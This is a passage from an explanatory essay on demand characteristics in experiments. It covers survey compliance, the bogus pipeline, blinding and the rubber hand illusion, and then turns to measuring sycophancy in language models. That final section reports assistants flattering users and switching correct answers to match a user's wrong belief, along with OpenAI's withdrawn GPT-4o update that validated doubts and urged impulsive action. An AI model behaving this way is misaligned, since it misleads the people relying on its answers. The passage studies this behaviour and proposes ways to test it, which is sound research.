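People might have been unwilling to help or unable to work out how, so Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the war experiment and by about 5 in the welfare experiment, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Among people recruited through Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, the bonus made no detectable difference. So at least some people on Mechanical Turk could produce the desired result when paid, but there was no sign that they did so without payment.

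People who were not told the hypothesis could still have guessed it. To check whether good guessers inflate results, Mummolo and Peterson looked at how people who had correctly identified the purpose of one experiment behaved in the next. Among people with no extra information, the treatment effect was 6 points larger for the good guessers, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference was real and came entirely from a wish to help, it would have raised the average effect from 18 points to about 21. When they subtracted 3 points from each of 40 published survey results, only two lost statistical significance. This is reassuring for most survey experiments, but a 3-point bias would be a serious problem for a study whose whole effect was 3 points.

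A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), drew on work by Sood to suggest another possible reason the announcements had little effect, which is that many people may not have read them properly. Mummolo and Peterson had also noticed that many people could not identify a hypothesis they had seen minutes earlier, and that the Qualtrics participants, whose answers did not change even when they were offered money, seemed the least attentive. In the representative panel that de Quidt and colleagues used, about 65% of people failed a test of whether they read instructions, and those who passed responded significantly more to the announcements.

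If people ignore the instructions, they will probably miss subtler cues too, so the conclusion may still hold for surveys like these. Applying it to a laboratory is much riskier, because a student there sits opposite the experimenter and has little else to focus on.

### Smiling on request

Many people already have opinions about war or welfare before they answer survey questions on them. Answers about momentary feelings may be easier to influence, because a person asked "How happy are you now?" may not have a definite answer ready. The psychologist Nicholas Coles and colleagues varied the pressure to please in experiments on *facial feedback*, the idea that making an expression changes how a person feels, for example that smiling makes people happier. It is hard to hide the purpose of such an experiment from someone who is asked to smile and then rate their happiness.

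The researchers told some participants that they expected posing to affect emotions and others that they expected it would not. Both this information and participants' own beliefs about facial feedback affected the results. But posing still affected the reported emotions of people who had been told it would not, and of people who did not believe it could. A wish to please therefore probably explains only part of the usual result. The experiments could not remove every cue, since a participant who has to smile and then rate their mood may still suspect that the researchers expect an effect.

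*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) reports a small average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. That average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.31, but the individual effects vary. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within them, or about 0.33 combined. If they follow a bell curve around 0.21, roughly a quarter of them go against the hypothesis.

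Even two measures in the same study may therefore need separate tests. The pooled studies also used different announcements, tasks and participants, so we cannot tell from the variation which of these made people helpful or contrary.

Other recent results are closer to zero. Woodley and colleagues found no sign of an effect in their online experiments, even in a dictator game, which had been one of the tasks most sensitive to a mild announcement in the study by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. In *Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role*, Nudler, Zvi and colleagues returned to the kind of attitude conditioning that Page had doubted in 1969, in which people usually come to prefer things they have seen alongside something pleasant. In three experiments, the researchers told participants the hypothesis, and sometimes said that they expected the opposite pattern.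 These instructions hardly changed the effect. Page's subjects may have cooperated with the experimenter, but these results make it unlikely that cooperation explains most of the conditioning effect.

Economists who have reviewed the evidence are generally optimistic. Vesterlund, in *Experimenter Demand Effects*, knew of no case in which a wish to please had changed the basic conclusion of an experimental economics study. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough, that limits like those described above work well when doubts remain, and that the likely impact is limited. This may well be right for economics, where researchers usually pay people according to their choices. But Vesterlund also suggests that the good record is partly due to the precautions researchers take, so it would not justify dropping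 them.

### Why subtle cues could still matter

Announcing the hypothesis may have little effect because the participants already know it. Suppose a useless treatment seems to raise scores by 10 points because everyone guesses the hypothesis and plays along. If the researcher then states the hypothesis, nobody learns anything, and the apparent effect is still 10 points. We would expect an unchanged result whether the effect was real or came entirely from the cues.

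Telling participants the opposite hypothesis is a better test, because those who are trying to please the experimenter should then change their answers to fit it. Mummolo and Peterson did this in two of their experiments, and Nudler and colleagues did it too, and the results changed little. That is good evidence against simple compliance if participants believed what they were told. But if the procedure strongly suggests a different hypothesis from the one stated on the screen, they may believe the one the procedure suggests.

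Open pressure may also put people on their guard, as Orne suspected, whereas a cue they hardly notice gives them nothing to resist. Only 5% of participants defied a direct request, which counts against the idea that explicit pressure usually backfires. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because the request was to split money or invest differently, which hardly involved honesty. Someone who would happily give a stranger a little more money as a favour might refuse to report a pain they did not feel, yet report it if the experimenter's concern had led them to expect it.

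*Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* argues that false results of this kind generally arise from subtle cues that researchers do not notice. In Orne and Scheibe's experiment, the panic button and the release form did not state a hypothesis, but they may have made the men anxious enough to feel strange. Telling the men "we expect you to feel disoriented" would have conveyed much the same information but might have had less effect.

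A few studies have varied subtler cues directly, and their results disagree. De Quidt and colleagues mention an experiment by Bischoff and Frank in which an actor tried and failed to influence players in a laboratory game through the way he delivered the instructions. They also mention one by Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi in Sierra Leone, where the mere presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave in dictator games.

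### A machine that seems to know the answer

To raise the pressure to please, the experimenter has to choose which cue to add. Lowering the pressure can work even if nobody has identified the cues, because the aim is to make participants less willing or less able to act on them.

In 1971, the American psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed a way to lower the pressure to please. It became known as the *bogus pipeline* because the researcher pretends to have a direct line to what a person really thinks. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the subject and falsely tells him that a machine can read his attitudes from tiny muscle signals. To convince him, the experimenter first asks about opinions he gave earlier on a questionnaire and makes sure the machine displays the same answers. The experimenter then asks him to predict what the machine will show on the questions that matter.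 A subject who believes in the machine has little reason to lie, since he expects it to expose him.

Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that people answered differently when they thought a machine was checking them. On average, their answers shifted as we would expect if they were trying less hard to look good. The shift was larger when the instructions required them to guess the machine's reading. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity of Self-Reported Cigarette Smoking*, found that more people reported being frequent smokers when they thought a machine was checking than when researchers simply asked them. Few people have a reason to exaggerate how much they smoke, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

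These results concern a wish to look respectable, which is not always a wish to help the experimenter. For example, a smoker may deny smoking to an interviewer who would much rather hear that he smokes. The procedure should work against both motives, as long as the person knows that his answer is false. If Yung's students had believed that a machine could detect what they saw through the microscope, those who had drawn imaginary details out of politeness would have had a good reason to admit it. Those who really saw the details would have sincerely predicted that the machine would confirm them. The bogus pipeline can therefore help to separate complaisance from a suggestion effect, but not a suggestion effect from a genuine response.

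The machine also creates some pressure of its own. A person who is unsure of his attitude has to guess what an impressive instrument will show about him, and he may suppose that researchers would only build one to uncover something unpleasant. He might then report more prejudice than he feels. The larger effect when people had to guess the reading could therefore come from greater honesty or from this kind of guessing. Researchers can check some answers independently, for example by testing a smoker's saliva for nicotine, but there is no such test for most attitudes. The procedure also depends on every subject believing a lie. Orne's interviews about lie detection showed that people's ideas about such machines can vary a lot, and that some people hope to be caught.

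### Removing the audience, and keeping the experimenter in the dark

A simpler way to lower the pressure is to make answers anonymous. If the experimenter cannot find out who said what, nobody can earn her approval by giving a particular answer. In Evans and Orne's power-failure experiment, most simulators stopped pretending within seconds of believing they were alone.

Economists have tested anonymity mainly with the dictator game. In an ordinary version, the players do not know each other, but the experimenter can see what each one gives. In a *double-blind* version, she cannot connect the choices to the people either. De Quidt and colleagues compared their own results with four such studies and the one in Sierra Leone. The changes in these five studies reduced giving by about 21% on average. In De Quidt and colleagues' own experiments, people asked to give less gave 17% less than people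 asked to give more when the request was a mild announcement, and 42% less when it was a favour to the researchers. The mild announcements therefore had about the same effect as removing or adding an observer, which is some support for using them as limits. But two of the anonymity studies, by Hoffman and colleagues, found effects about as large as those of the favour or slightly larger.

People may give less in private because they no longer care what the experimenter thinks of them, or because they no longer feel they ought to be generous. If a researcher takes elaborate precautions to show that nobody will know how much money a player keeps, the player may also take them as a cue that she expects him to keep it. The economist George Loewenstein suggested that such cues could explain the results of Hoffman and colleagues. Less conspicuous anonymity would reduce this risk, but participants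 might not notice or trust it.

Anonymity also doesn't stop participants who want to help for the sake of helping. Someone who believes the study is useful can give answers that support its hypothesis even when nobody will know who gave them, much as people donate to charity anonymously. To prevent this, the experimenter has to keep participants from learning the hypothesis.

*Blinding* the experimenter helps with this. If she does not know which treatment a participant is getting, she cannot be warmer towards the treated group or more hopeful when she asks how they feel. Dumontpallier and Richet proposed blinding for Luys's sealed tubes in 1886. The experimenter may still hope for a result and influence everyone, but she cannot influence the two groups differently because of what she knows. In the worked example, a hopeful experimenter who raised every score by 5 points would turn 40 and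 50 into 45 and 55, and the difference would still be 10.

Many experiments now have no experimenter present. Mummolo and Peterson point out that online surveys remove the small signals people give in person, which researchers have long considered the main source of pressure in laboratories. They also cite White and colleagues, who changed the apparent race and gender of the researcher named on an online consent form and found no effect on the results. The absence of in-person signals online is another reason not to assume that pressure would be just as weak in a laboratory.

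Even perfectly blinding the experimenter doesn't remove the cues in the treatment itself. A participant can see a panic button in the room even if the experimenter doesn't know it is there. Blinding the participants is better where possible, for example by giving both groups identical capsules, but people can often tell a strong drug from an inactive one by its side effects, and they know when they are smiling. In such cases, the control group needs a treatment that looks equally promising, so that both groups expect about the same benefit.

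Readers of published experiments may not be able to tell whether anyone took these precautions. Klein and colleagues (2012) examined the method sections of experiments in two leading psychology journals and found that they usually gave very little or no information about what could have shaped the experimenters' expectations or given participants cues.

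## When expectation changes what the subject feels: the rubber hand illusion

Researchers can use a fake lie detector, an empty room or a cash reward to identify subjects who knowingly give false answers, but not subjects who truthfully report feelings that the experimenter's cues produced. Psychologists have debated this problem in unusual detail for the rubber hand illusion, partly because both sides can analyse the same public data.

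Botvinick and Cohen first described the illusion in 1998. A participant sits at a table with one hand hidden and a realistic rubber hand in front of him. The experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes, in the same place and at the same time. Most people soon report that they feel the brush on the rubber hand and that the rubber hand seems to be theirs. The usual explanation is that people treat the stroke they see and the stroke they feel as one event, and sight "captures" touch (summarized in Christos, Mulholland and colleagues, 2025, *The curious transference of sensations in the ‘mismatched-palm’ rubber hand illusion*).

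Participants usually rate three statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Two are about feeling the touch on the rubber hand, and the third is "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". Researchers also use indirect measures. They may ask participants to point to their hidden hand before and after the stroking, to see whether the answer moves towards the rubber hand (*proprioceptive drift*). They may also threaten the rubber hand with a knife and measure how much the participant's skin sweats.

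### Why stroking out of time is a doubtful control

To rule out politeness and suggestion, researchers usually repeat the procedure with the two brushes out of sync, so that sight and touch no longer match. Ratings fall in this condition. Researchers have often attributed any remaining agreement to suggestion or compliance, and taken the difference between the two conditions as evidence of a real illusion.

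Comparing stroking in time with stroking out of time works as a control only if people expect as much from one as from the other. Lush (2020), in *Demand characteristics confound the rubber hand illusion*, checked this with a version of Orne's pre-inquiry. People who had only learned about the procedure said what they would expect to feel, and their answers resembled the usual results. Reader (2022), in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, did the same using a video, and people again expected more from stroking in time.

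*Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* reports figures from a larger group. After 140 people watched a one-minute video, their average expectation rating for the three statements was 1.7 for stroking in time and 0.2 for stroking out of time, a gap of 1.5 points. The 73 who had never heard of the procedure gave the same averages. When Lush and colleagues ran a real experiment, participants' ratings of the two conditions differed by 1.6. The two scales have different labels, so the close match may be partly luck, but the usual control clearly does not hold expectations constant.

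### Measuring phenomenological control

People could meet these expectations by faking, by deliberately imagining the feeling, or by phenomenological control, in which they produce the feeling without noticing that they are doing so. Researchers test people's capacity for phenomenological control by giving them a series of suggestions and asking how strongly they felt each one.

The Sussex-Waterloo Scale of Hypnotizability measures how people respond to ten suggestions presented as hypnosis. The Phenomenological Control Scale uses adapted versions of these suggestions without mentioning hypnosis. Participants hear, for example, that their hand is getting heavy, that a mosquito is nearby, that they have a sweet taste in their mouth, or that a screen showing three balls has only two. They rate each experience from 0 to 5, and their score is the average.

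In *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, Imaizumi and Suzuki (2025) gave the scale online to 261 people, with a synthetic voice making the suggestions. Heaviness in the hand was the easiest experience to produce, averaging 2.97, while imaginary music averaged 0.65 and failing to see the third ball averaged 0.63. The overall average was 1.82. When 152 participants took the test again a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.78, so the scale measures something fairly stable.

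This does not show that the scale measures experience. Someone who falsely reports feeling a mosquito to be helpful gets the same score as someone who felt it, and may give the same false report a month later. Lush and colleagues argue that responses to suggestion are genuine, because highly hypnotizable people behave differently from people pretending to be hypnotized, and some patients have had apparently painless surgery under hypnotic suggestion. But this evidence comes mainly from people who respond strongly to hypnosis, and the average participant in a rubber hand experiment does not.

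### Testing 353 students

Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, gave 353 psychology students the hypnotizability scale and then tested them on the rubber hand illusion. Each student had one minute of stroking in time and one minute of stroking out of time, in alternating order. The average suggestibility score was about 1.6 out of 5.

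The researchers tried to change what the students expected by playing them a recording. It told one group that the illusion would be strongest when the strokes coincided, and another that it would be strongest with a delay of about a third of a second, supposedly because the brain needs time to combine sight and touch. A third group heard neither claim. The attempt failed, because even the students who had heard the argument for a delay expected more from stroking in time (0.9, against 0.2 for stroking out of time). The procedure itself evidently influenced their expectations more than the recording did.

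The researchers had also preregistered a test of whether more suggestible people show a larger *difference* in ratings between the two kinds of stroking. Among the 124 students in the third group, this difference showed no clear relationship with suggestibility, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

In an unplanned analysis, they then pooled all the students and looked at each condition separately. For every extra point of suggestibility, the average rating of the three statements rose by 0.57 after stroking in time and by 0.70 after stroking out of time. Suggestibility accounted for 9% of the variation between people in both conditions (R² = 0.09). More suggestible students were also more likely to agree that the rubber hand had begun to *look* like their own, with similar freckles or skin tone, which is not part of the usual illusion. Here suggestibility accounted for 11%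 to 12% of the variation.

Suggestibility was more weakly linked to felt hand position. After stroking in time, drift increased by 0.58 cm for each point of suggestibility, but suggestibility accounted for only 2% of the variation in drift. The result for stroking out of time was inconclusive. Students who expected more from stroking in time also gave higher ratings afterwards, with expectation accounting for 6% of the variation, but there was no clear sign that they showed more drift.

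The same article reports on people who feel touch or pain when they see it happen to somebody else. The researchers matched existing records of such reports with suggestibility scores. Among 404 people who had watched 16 clips of injuries and injections, each extra point of suggestibility was associated with feeling pain in 1.25 more clips. Among 154 people who had watched 14 clips of someone being touched, each extra point was associated with feeling touch in 0.83 more clips. Suggestibility accounted for about 7% of the variation in pain reports and 6% in touch reports. These results make it less likely that the rubber hand findings come only from doing two similar tasks close together.

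Lush and colleagues concluded that phenomenological control explains these experiences at least partly, and perhaps entirely. They also acknowledged that their evidence was correlational.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They relied on the difference between the ratings for the two kinds of stroking, now calculated for all 353 students, and found that its correlation with suggestibility was −0.07. They calculated that the data were 5.7 times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. For drift, the ratio was only 1.7, which is close to no evidence either way.

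They also divided the students into four groups by suggestibility. All four groups rated the illusion higher when the strokes on the real and rubber hands were synchronized, and even the least suggestible group agreed on average that they had felt it. More suggestible students also gave higher ratings in the control condition and on the statement about freckles, so Ehrsson and colleagues thought suggestibility affected answers in general. Some people might be more willing to agree with strange statements.

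Lush and Seth (2022), replying to Ehrsson and colleagues, did not dispute the calculation but objected that the difference is a poor measure of the illusion because people expect more from stroking in time. They relied instead on the slope for stroking in time alone, which they considered large, at about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for each point of suggestibility. For the statement "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand", the slope was 0.76. Only students who scored above 2 for suggestibility, the top 31%, would be expected to rate that statement at 1 or more. From their slope and the averages, we calculate that a student who scored 0 would be expected to disagree slightly, at about −0.5. The least suggestible students may therefore have agreed with the statements about touch without feeling that the hand was theirs.

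Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, pointed out that a straight line depends on its starting height as well as its slope. We can use the lines they fitted to calculate the expected average of the three ratings at different levels of suggestibility.

| Suggestibility | Stroking in time | Stroking out of time | Difference |
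|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −1.47 | 1.80 |
| 1.6 (about average) | 1.26 | −0.38 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.57 | 1.50 |

The ratings in both columns rise with suggestibility, while the difference between them stays about the same or shrinks a little. Lush and Seth described the rise and Ehrsson and colleagues described the difference, so both groups were right about the numbers.

The steady difference fits poorly with the idea that phenomenological control produces the illusion. If everyone expects more from stroking in time, those who are best at turning expectations into feelings should show the biggest difference. Lush and Seth replied that the gap in *expectations* was no larger among suggestible students. They proposed that highly suggestible people meet the expectation by having the experience, while the others meet it by adjusting their answers. This is possible, but the less suggestible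 students would have to adjust their answers by roughly as much as the others' feelings change. The proposal also makes the theory harder to test, because either a widening gap or a steady one would fit it. Bernheim's test with coloured glasses had a similar weakness.

Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020) found the same pattern in separate data. In *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*, they compared 21 highly hypnotizable people with 19 who hardly responded to hypnosis. The highly hypnotizable group reported more ownership of the rubber hand overall, but the difference between the two kinds of stroking was similar in both groups.

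Slater and Ehrsson also argued that the timing of the strokes matters two to three times as much as suggestibility. One of their comparisons was between the effect of changing the timing and the effect of one extra point of suggestibility, but a point is an arbitrary unit. The students' scores ran up to 3.75, and over that range suggestibility would make a larger difference than timing. A better comparison is how much each factor helps to predict ratings that weren't used to fit the model. Leaving out timing made these predictions worse by about three times as much as leaving out suggestibility, and leaving out expectations made almost no difference.

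This is good evidence that the timing of the strokes strongly affects what people report. It does not show that timing works only through the senses, because changing the timing also changes what people expect. The model accounted for expectations only through two quick ratings taken before the stroking began. If those ratings missed part of what people expected, or if expectations changed during the stroking, their effect would appear in the model as an effect of timing.

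### Hand position, sweat and virtual bodies

A bodily response can depend on what a person has learned to expect, as with the muscle contractures at the Salpêtrière. Indirect measures such as sweating may therefore still reflect expectation, even though few people deliberately sweat to support a theory.

*Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* tested whether outsiders could guess these results too. The 140 people who watched the video marked where they would expect to feel their hidden hand. On average, they expected it to shift 4.5 cm towards the rubber hand after both hands were stroked in time with each other, and 1.7 cm after they were stroked out of time. In a second experiment, 45 people were told about a procedure in which someone suddenly stabs the rubber hand while electrodes record the participant's response. 41 of them thought the experimenter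 would expect a stronger response after stroking in time.

People can also influence such responses. The same article cites research in which participants deliberately changed their skin response, and another experiment in which skin response changed when participants imagined that arms on a screen were their own. Even being asked about a measure can act as a cue. People were much more likely to expect to feel their real hand drifting towards the rubber one if they had just answered questions about hand position. Researchers normally treat that feeling as a control item, which participants are not supposed to report.

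Outsiders guessed the direction of the drift correctly but overestimated its size. In the experiment with 353 students, the average drift was about 1 cm after stroking in time and 0.5 cm after stroking out of time. If participants were acting out what outsiders expect, they might have moved their answers further, although the two set-ups were not identical. As with any pre-inquiry, a correct guess does not show that participants acted on the same expectation.

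*Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* (Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler, 2022) reports a closer comparison, made in virtual reality. In the experiment, 44 people kicked soap bubbles with a virtual body that moved either with them or after a noticeable delay. In some trials the body was invisible. Another 111 people watched videos of the task online and answered as if they had taken part. Both groups rated from 0 to 6 how much the body seemed to be theirs.

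The viewers correctly predicted that a delay or an invisible body would lower the ratings. But they underestimated the effect of the delay, predicting a drop of 1.6 points in ownership ratings when the drop in virtual reality was 2.5. They overestimated the effect of an invisible body, predicting a drop of 1.3 points when it was 0.8. So something about doing the task changed the answers in ways the viewers did not predict. That could be the sensory experience itself, or cues that the video did not convey.

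Forster and colleagues also measured suggestibility, using exercises that did not mention hypnosis. More suggestible people gave higher ownership ratings when the virtual body lagged behind their movements, but suggestibility had no clear relationship with ratings when the body moved in time with them. The gap between the two conditions was therefore smaller in more suggestible people. If suggestion had created the gap, we would expect it to be larger in them.

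Slater and Ehrsson put more weight on results that participants could hardly guess. In some experiments, the illusion fades gradually as the delay between the strokes increases and disappears at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. In another, adding visual noise made people accept longer delays. Lush and Seth saw no reason to think that these tests were safe from demand characteristics. A participant who expects the illusion only when the strokes coincide may say yes whenever they seem roughly in time, without knowing at what delay the illusion is supposed to disappear. Visual noise could have its effect by making the delay harder to notice. Expectation would be a much weaker explanation if a delay too short for participants to notice still changed the illusion.

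Brain activity doesn't settle the question either. Slater and Ehrsson argue that participants don't know which areas of the brain should respond and couldn't activate them selectively if they did. Lush and colleagues reply that suggested pain produces patterns of brain activity similar to those of physical pain. Recordings from monkeys' brains, which Slater and Ehrsson also cite, are better evidence that a purely sensory mechanism exists, since monkeys are unlikely to know the hypothesis. But the recordings don't show how much this mechanism contributes to a student's questionnaire rating.

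### Looking for a fairer comparison

Lush, Seth and Dienes proposed a two-step way to build a better control. The researcher first looks for a comparison that people expect to produce as strong an experience as the illusion. She then checks that both experiences are equally easy to produce by suggestion, because people may expect two things equally and still find one harder to feel. For example, the comparison could be stroking the real hand with a beam of light, which provides no touch. If people expected as much ownership of the rubber hand from the light as from a brush, and could imagine it as easily, any extra ownership with the brush would be evidence that touch itself contributes to the feeling.

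*Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement* describes a 2025 experiment that compared the illusion with a suggestion. The researchers used the hypnotizability scale's suggestion that one's arm cannot move, without the hypnotic relaxation, and paced it to last about 90 seconds, as long as the rubber hand procedure. They chose it because it resembles a common feeling in the illusion, that one's real hand is no longer one's own. This is a closer comparison than stroking out of time, since both procedures encourage people to feel something strange in the arm. But people may still expect one effect more than the other, even when the timing and feeling are similar.

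Other recent experiments use simpler checks. *The Somatic Rubber Hand Illusion does not modulate perceived hand position* (2026) describes a version for children with severe visual impairments, who rated from 1 to 5 whether they seemed to be brushing their own hand. At the end, the researchers asked the children whether they had felt that they had grown a third hand, and accepted a child's ratings only if the answer was 2 or lower. This should catch children who agree with everything. It would miss a child who finds the idea of a third hand silly but has understood from the procedure that he is supposed to feel himself brushing his own hand. It could also exclude a child who really felt something like a third hand.

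*Unisensory and Multisensory Processing in the Integration of Bodily Information* (2026) describes a study that measured brain activity during the illusion and included a suggestibility questionnaire. The researchers analysed data from 36 students. They had calculated that 34 would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference between the conditions, but they would have needed about 85 to detect a correlation as large as the one Lush and colleagues found. A study of 36 people would miss such a correlation more often than not, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

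### What a correlation with suggestibility can show

A correlation like this is weak evidence about any one person's report. If suggestibility accounts for 9% of the variation in ratings, knowing a student's suggestibility score reduces the error in predicting his rating by only about 5%. If a highly suggestible student and a less suggestible one both rate ownership at 2, the first may have felt what the brushes would make most people feel, and the second may have answered out of politeness. Their scores make some explanations slightly more likely, but they can't show where either feeling came from or whether either student was sincere.

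The correlation can't show how much of the average effect comes from expectation either. If expectation added 2 points to everybody's rating and the senses added nothing, expectation would produce the whole effect, but suggestibility wouldn't correlate with the ratings. Now suppose the illusion is entirely sensory, but suggestible people rely more on sight when locating their hands. Their ratings would be higher, and the correlation could look like the one Lush and colleagues found. Slater and Ehrsson think something like this is possible, though they call it speculative.

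The correlation does make it risky to compare raw ratings between groups. If patients report more ownership than healthy volunteers, they might be more suggestible, or readier to agree with odd statements. Slater and Ehrsson recommend matching such groups for suggestibility, or giving both the same control condition and comparing each group's difference from it. Random assignment makes the problem much smaller. They calculated that two random groups of 30 people have only about a 1% chance of differing by half a point or more in average suggestibility. At the slope Lush and colleagues found, a half-point difference would change the ratings by about 0.3 points.

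## Testing whether a language model is answering to please the user

Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's opinions of their answers. Typically, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The company then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, this process unintentionally rewards agreement.

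The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), the study found sycophantic answers in all five assistants it tested. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that both the human raters and the models trained on their choices often preferred a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. Sharma and colleagues also challenged a model's answer without giving a reason, for example by asking "Are you sure?".

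Sycophancy is still common in 2026. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave three widely used models real questions that people had asked chatbots, and sycophancy was among the four most frequent faults in the replies. Newer models resist some leading questions that older ones went along with, but they still go along with others, so a test's result depends heavily on how the experimenter asks.

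### How good ratings hid the fault

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and explained in a second post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, how it had missed the problem.

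OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

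The A/B test was a poor check because people who enjoy being agreed with will rate an agreeable model highly. OpenAI concluded that user feedback, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, had probably made the model more sycophantic, so the same preference influenced both the training and the test. Asking more users would not have helped, since a rating combines how useful an answer is with how pleasant it is to read. An experimenter has to keep the question the same and change only what the user seems to want to hear to separate the two.

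### Asking the same question four ways

This is easier to test in a model than in a person, because a person remembers the questions they have already answered. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question under every condition by starting a new conversation each time and turning off any feature that carries information between conversations.

The experimenter first asks the question neutrally several times, in separate conversations. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will change even when the question doesn't. The experimenter needs to know how often this happens before attributing any change to the user. Letting the model answer "uncertain" also helps, because otherwise a guess looks the same as a confident answer.

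Next, the experimenter adds a statement of the user's belief, such as "I think the answer is yes", which is true in one conversation and false in another. Testing only false beliefs would show how often a model abandons a right answer, but not why. A model that follows the user should do better when the user is right and worse when the user is wrong. If it does worse in both cases, perhaps any stated opinion makes it less likely to commit to an answer.

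In another set of conversations, the user pushes back on the model's first answer without offering an argument. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, so the fair comparison is with conversations in which the user simply asks the model to answer again. Which answers change also matters, because a model that is really checking its work should give up more of its wrong answers than its right ones, a pattern we wouldn't expect if it were only giving way to the user.

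Finally, the experimenter compares the answers question by question and counts each kind of change. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On the first neutral run, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and is uncertain about the other 20. The experimenter then asks the questions twice more, once neutrally and once with the user stating the wrong answer to each.

| Change from the first run | Neutral question repeated | User states the wrong answer |
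|---|---|---|
| Correct to incorrect | 4 | 6 |
| Uncertain to incorrect | 3 | 11 |
| Correct to uncertain | 4 | 3 |
| Uncertain to correct | 4 | 2 |
| Incorrect to correct | 4 | 1 |
| Incorrect to uncertain | 3 | 1 |
| **All changes** | **22** | **24** |

When the user states the wrong answer, 17 answers move to it, compared with 7 in the neutral repeat, and only 2 move away from it, compared with 7. The model ends up with 35 wrong answers instead of 20. A third of that increase comes from answers that didn't change when they otherwise might have, which a count of changed answers can't show. It would be wrong to conclude from the last column that the model gave way 24 times, or to subtract the 22 random changes and conclude that the user had almost no effect.

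The model switched to the user's answer more often when it had been uncertain, doing so on 11 of 20 such questions (55%), compared with 6 of the 60 it had answered correctly (10%).

### Three Chinese models and 12,165 questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted changes in this way in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches to Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, with *reasoning* (working through a problem in writing before answering) turned on or off. Each model answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to a neutral version of each question, to versions in which the user said "I think the answer is Yes" or "No", and to those same opinionated versions with an added instruction not to accommodate the user. This produced 364,941 answers.

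| Model | Reasoning | Correct, neutral | Correct, user wrong | Correct, user right | Incorrect, neutral | Incorrect, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 53.3% | 51.7% | 57.0% | 20.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen | On | 61.3% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek | Off | 51.5% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek | On | 56.7% | 54.8% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Doubao | Off | 44.3% | 42.1% | 52.7% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
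| Doubao | On | 62.8% | 63.0% | 73.1% | 21.1% | 31.1% |

In most rows, the model does better when the user is right and worse when the user is wrong. When the user held a wrong belief, Doubao with reasoning's share of incorrect answers rose by 10 points, because it answered "uncertain" much less often. Its share of correct answers barely changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this effect.

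When the user stated a wrong belief, 12.1% of the correct answers from DeepSeek without reasoning became incorrect and 18.4% became uncertain, the highest rates in the study. Much of this loss was probably random variation or a reaction to hearing any opinion, because the model's accuracy fell by almost as much when the user was right, which sycophancy can't explain. Regression estimates by Liu and colleagues support this interpretation. They imply that the odds of DeepSeek keeping a correct answer were about 29% lower when the user was wrong than when the user was right, compared with about 78% lower for Qwen and 83% lower for Doubao.

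Liu and colleagues do not report how often answers changed when they repeated the neutral question, so we can't tell how many of the changes were random. They did run 100 of the questions ten times in every condition, and the rates of change were fairly stable from one run to the next. But a rate can be stable even if most of the changes are random.

A preference for "yes" or "no" may also have affected the results. With reasoning off, when the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 points on questions whose true answer was "yes" but rose by 4 to 10 points on those whose true answer was "no". A model that was agreeing with the user would have done worse on both. These models may have become more likely to say "no" whenever the user gave an opinion, which would look like agreement when the true answer was "yes" and like independence when it was "no".

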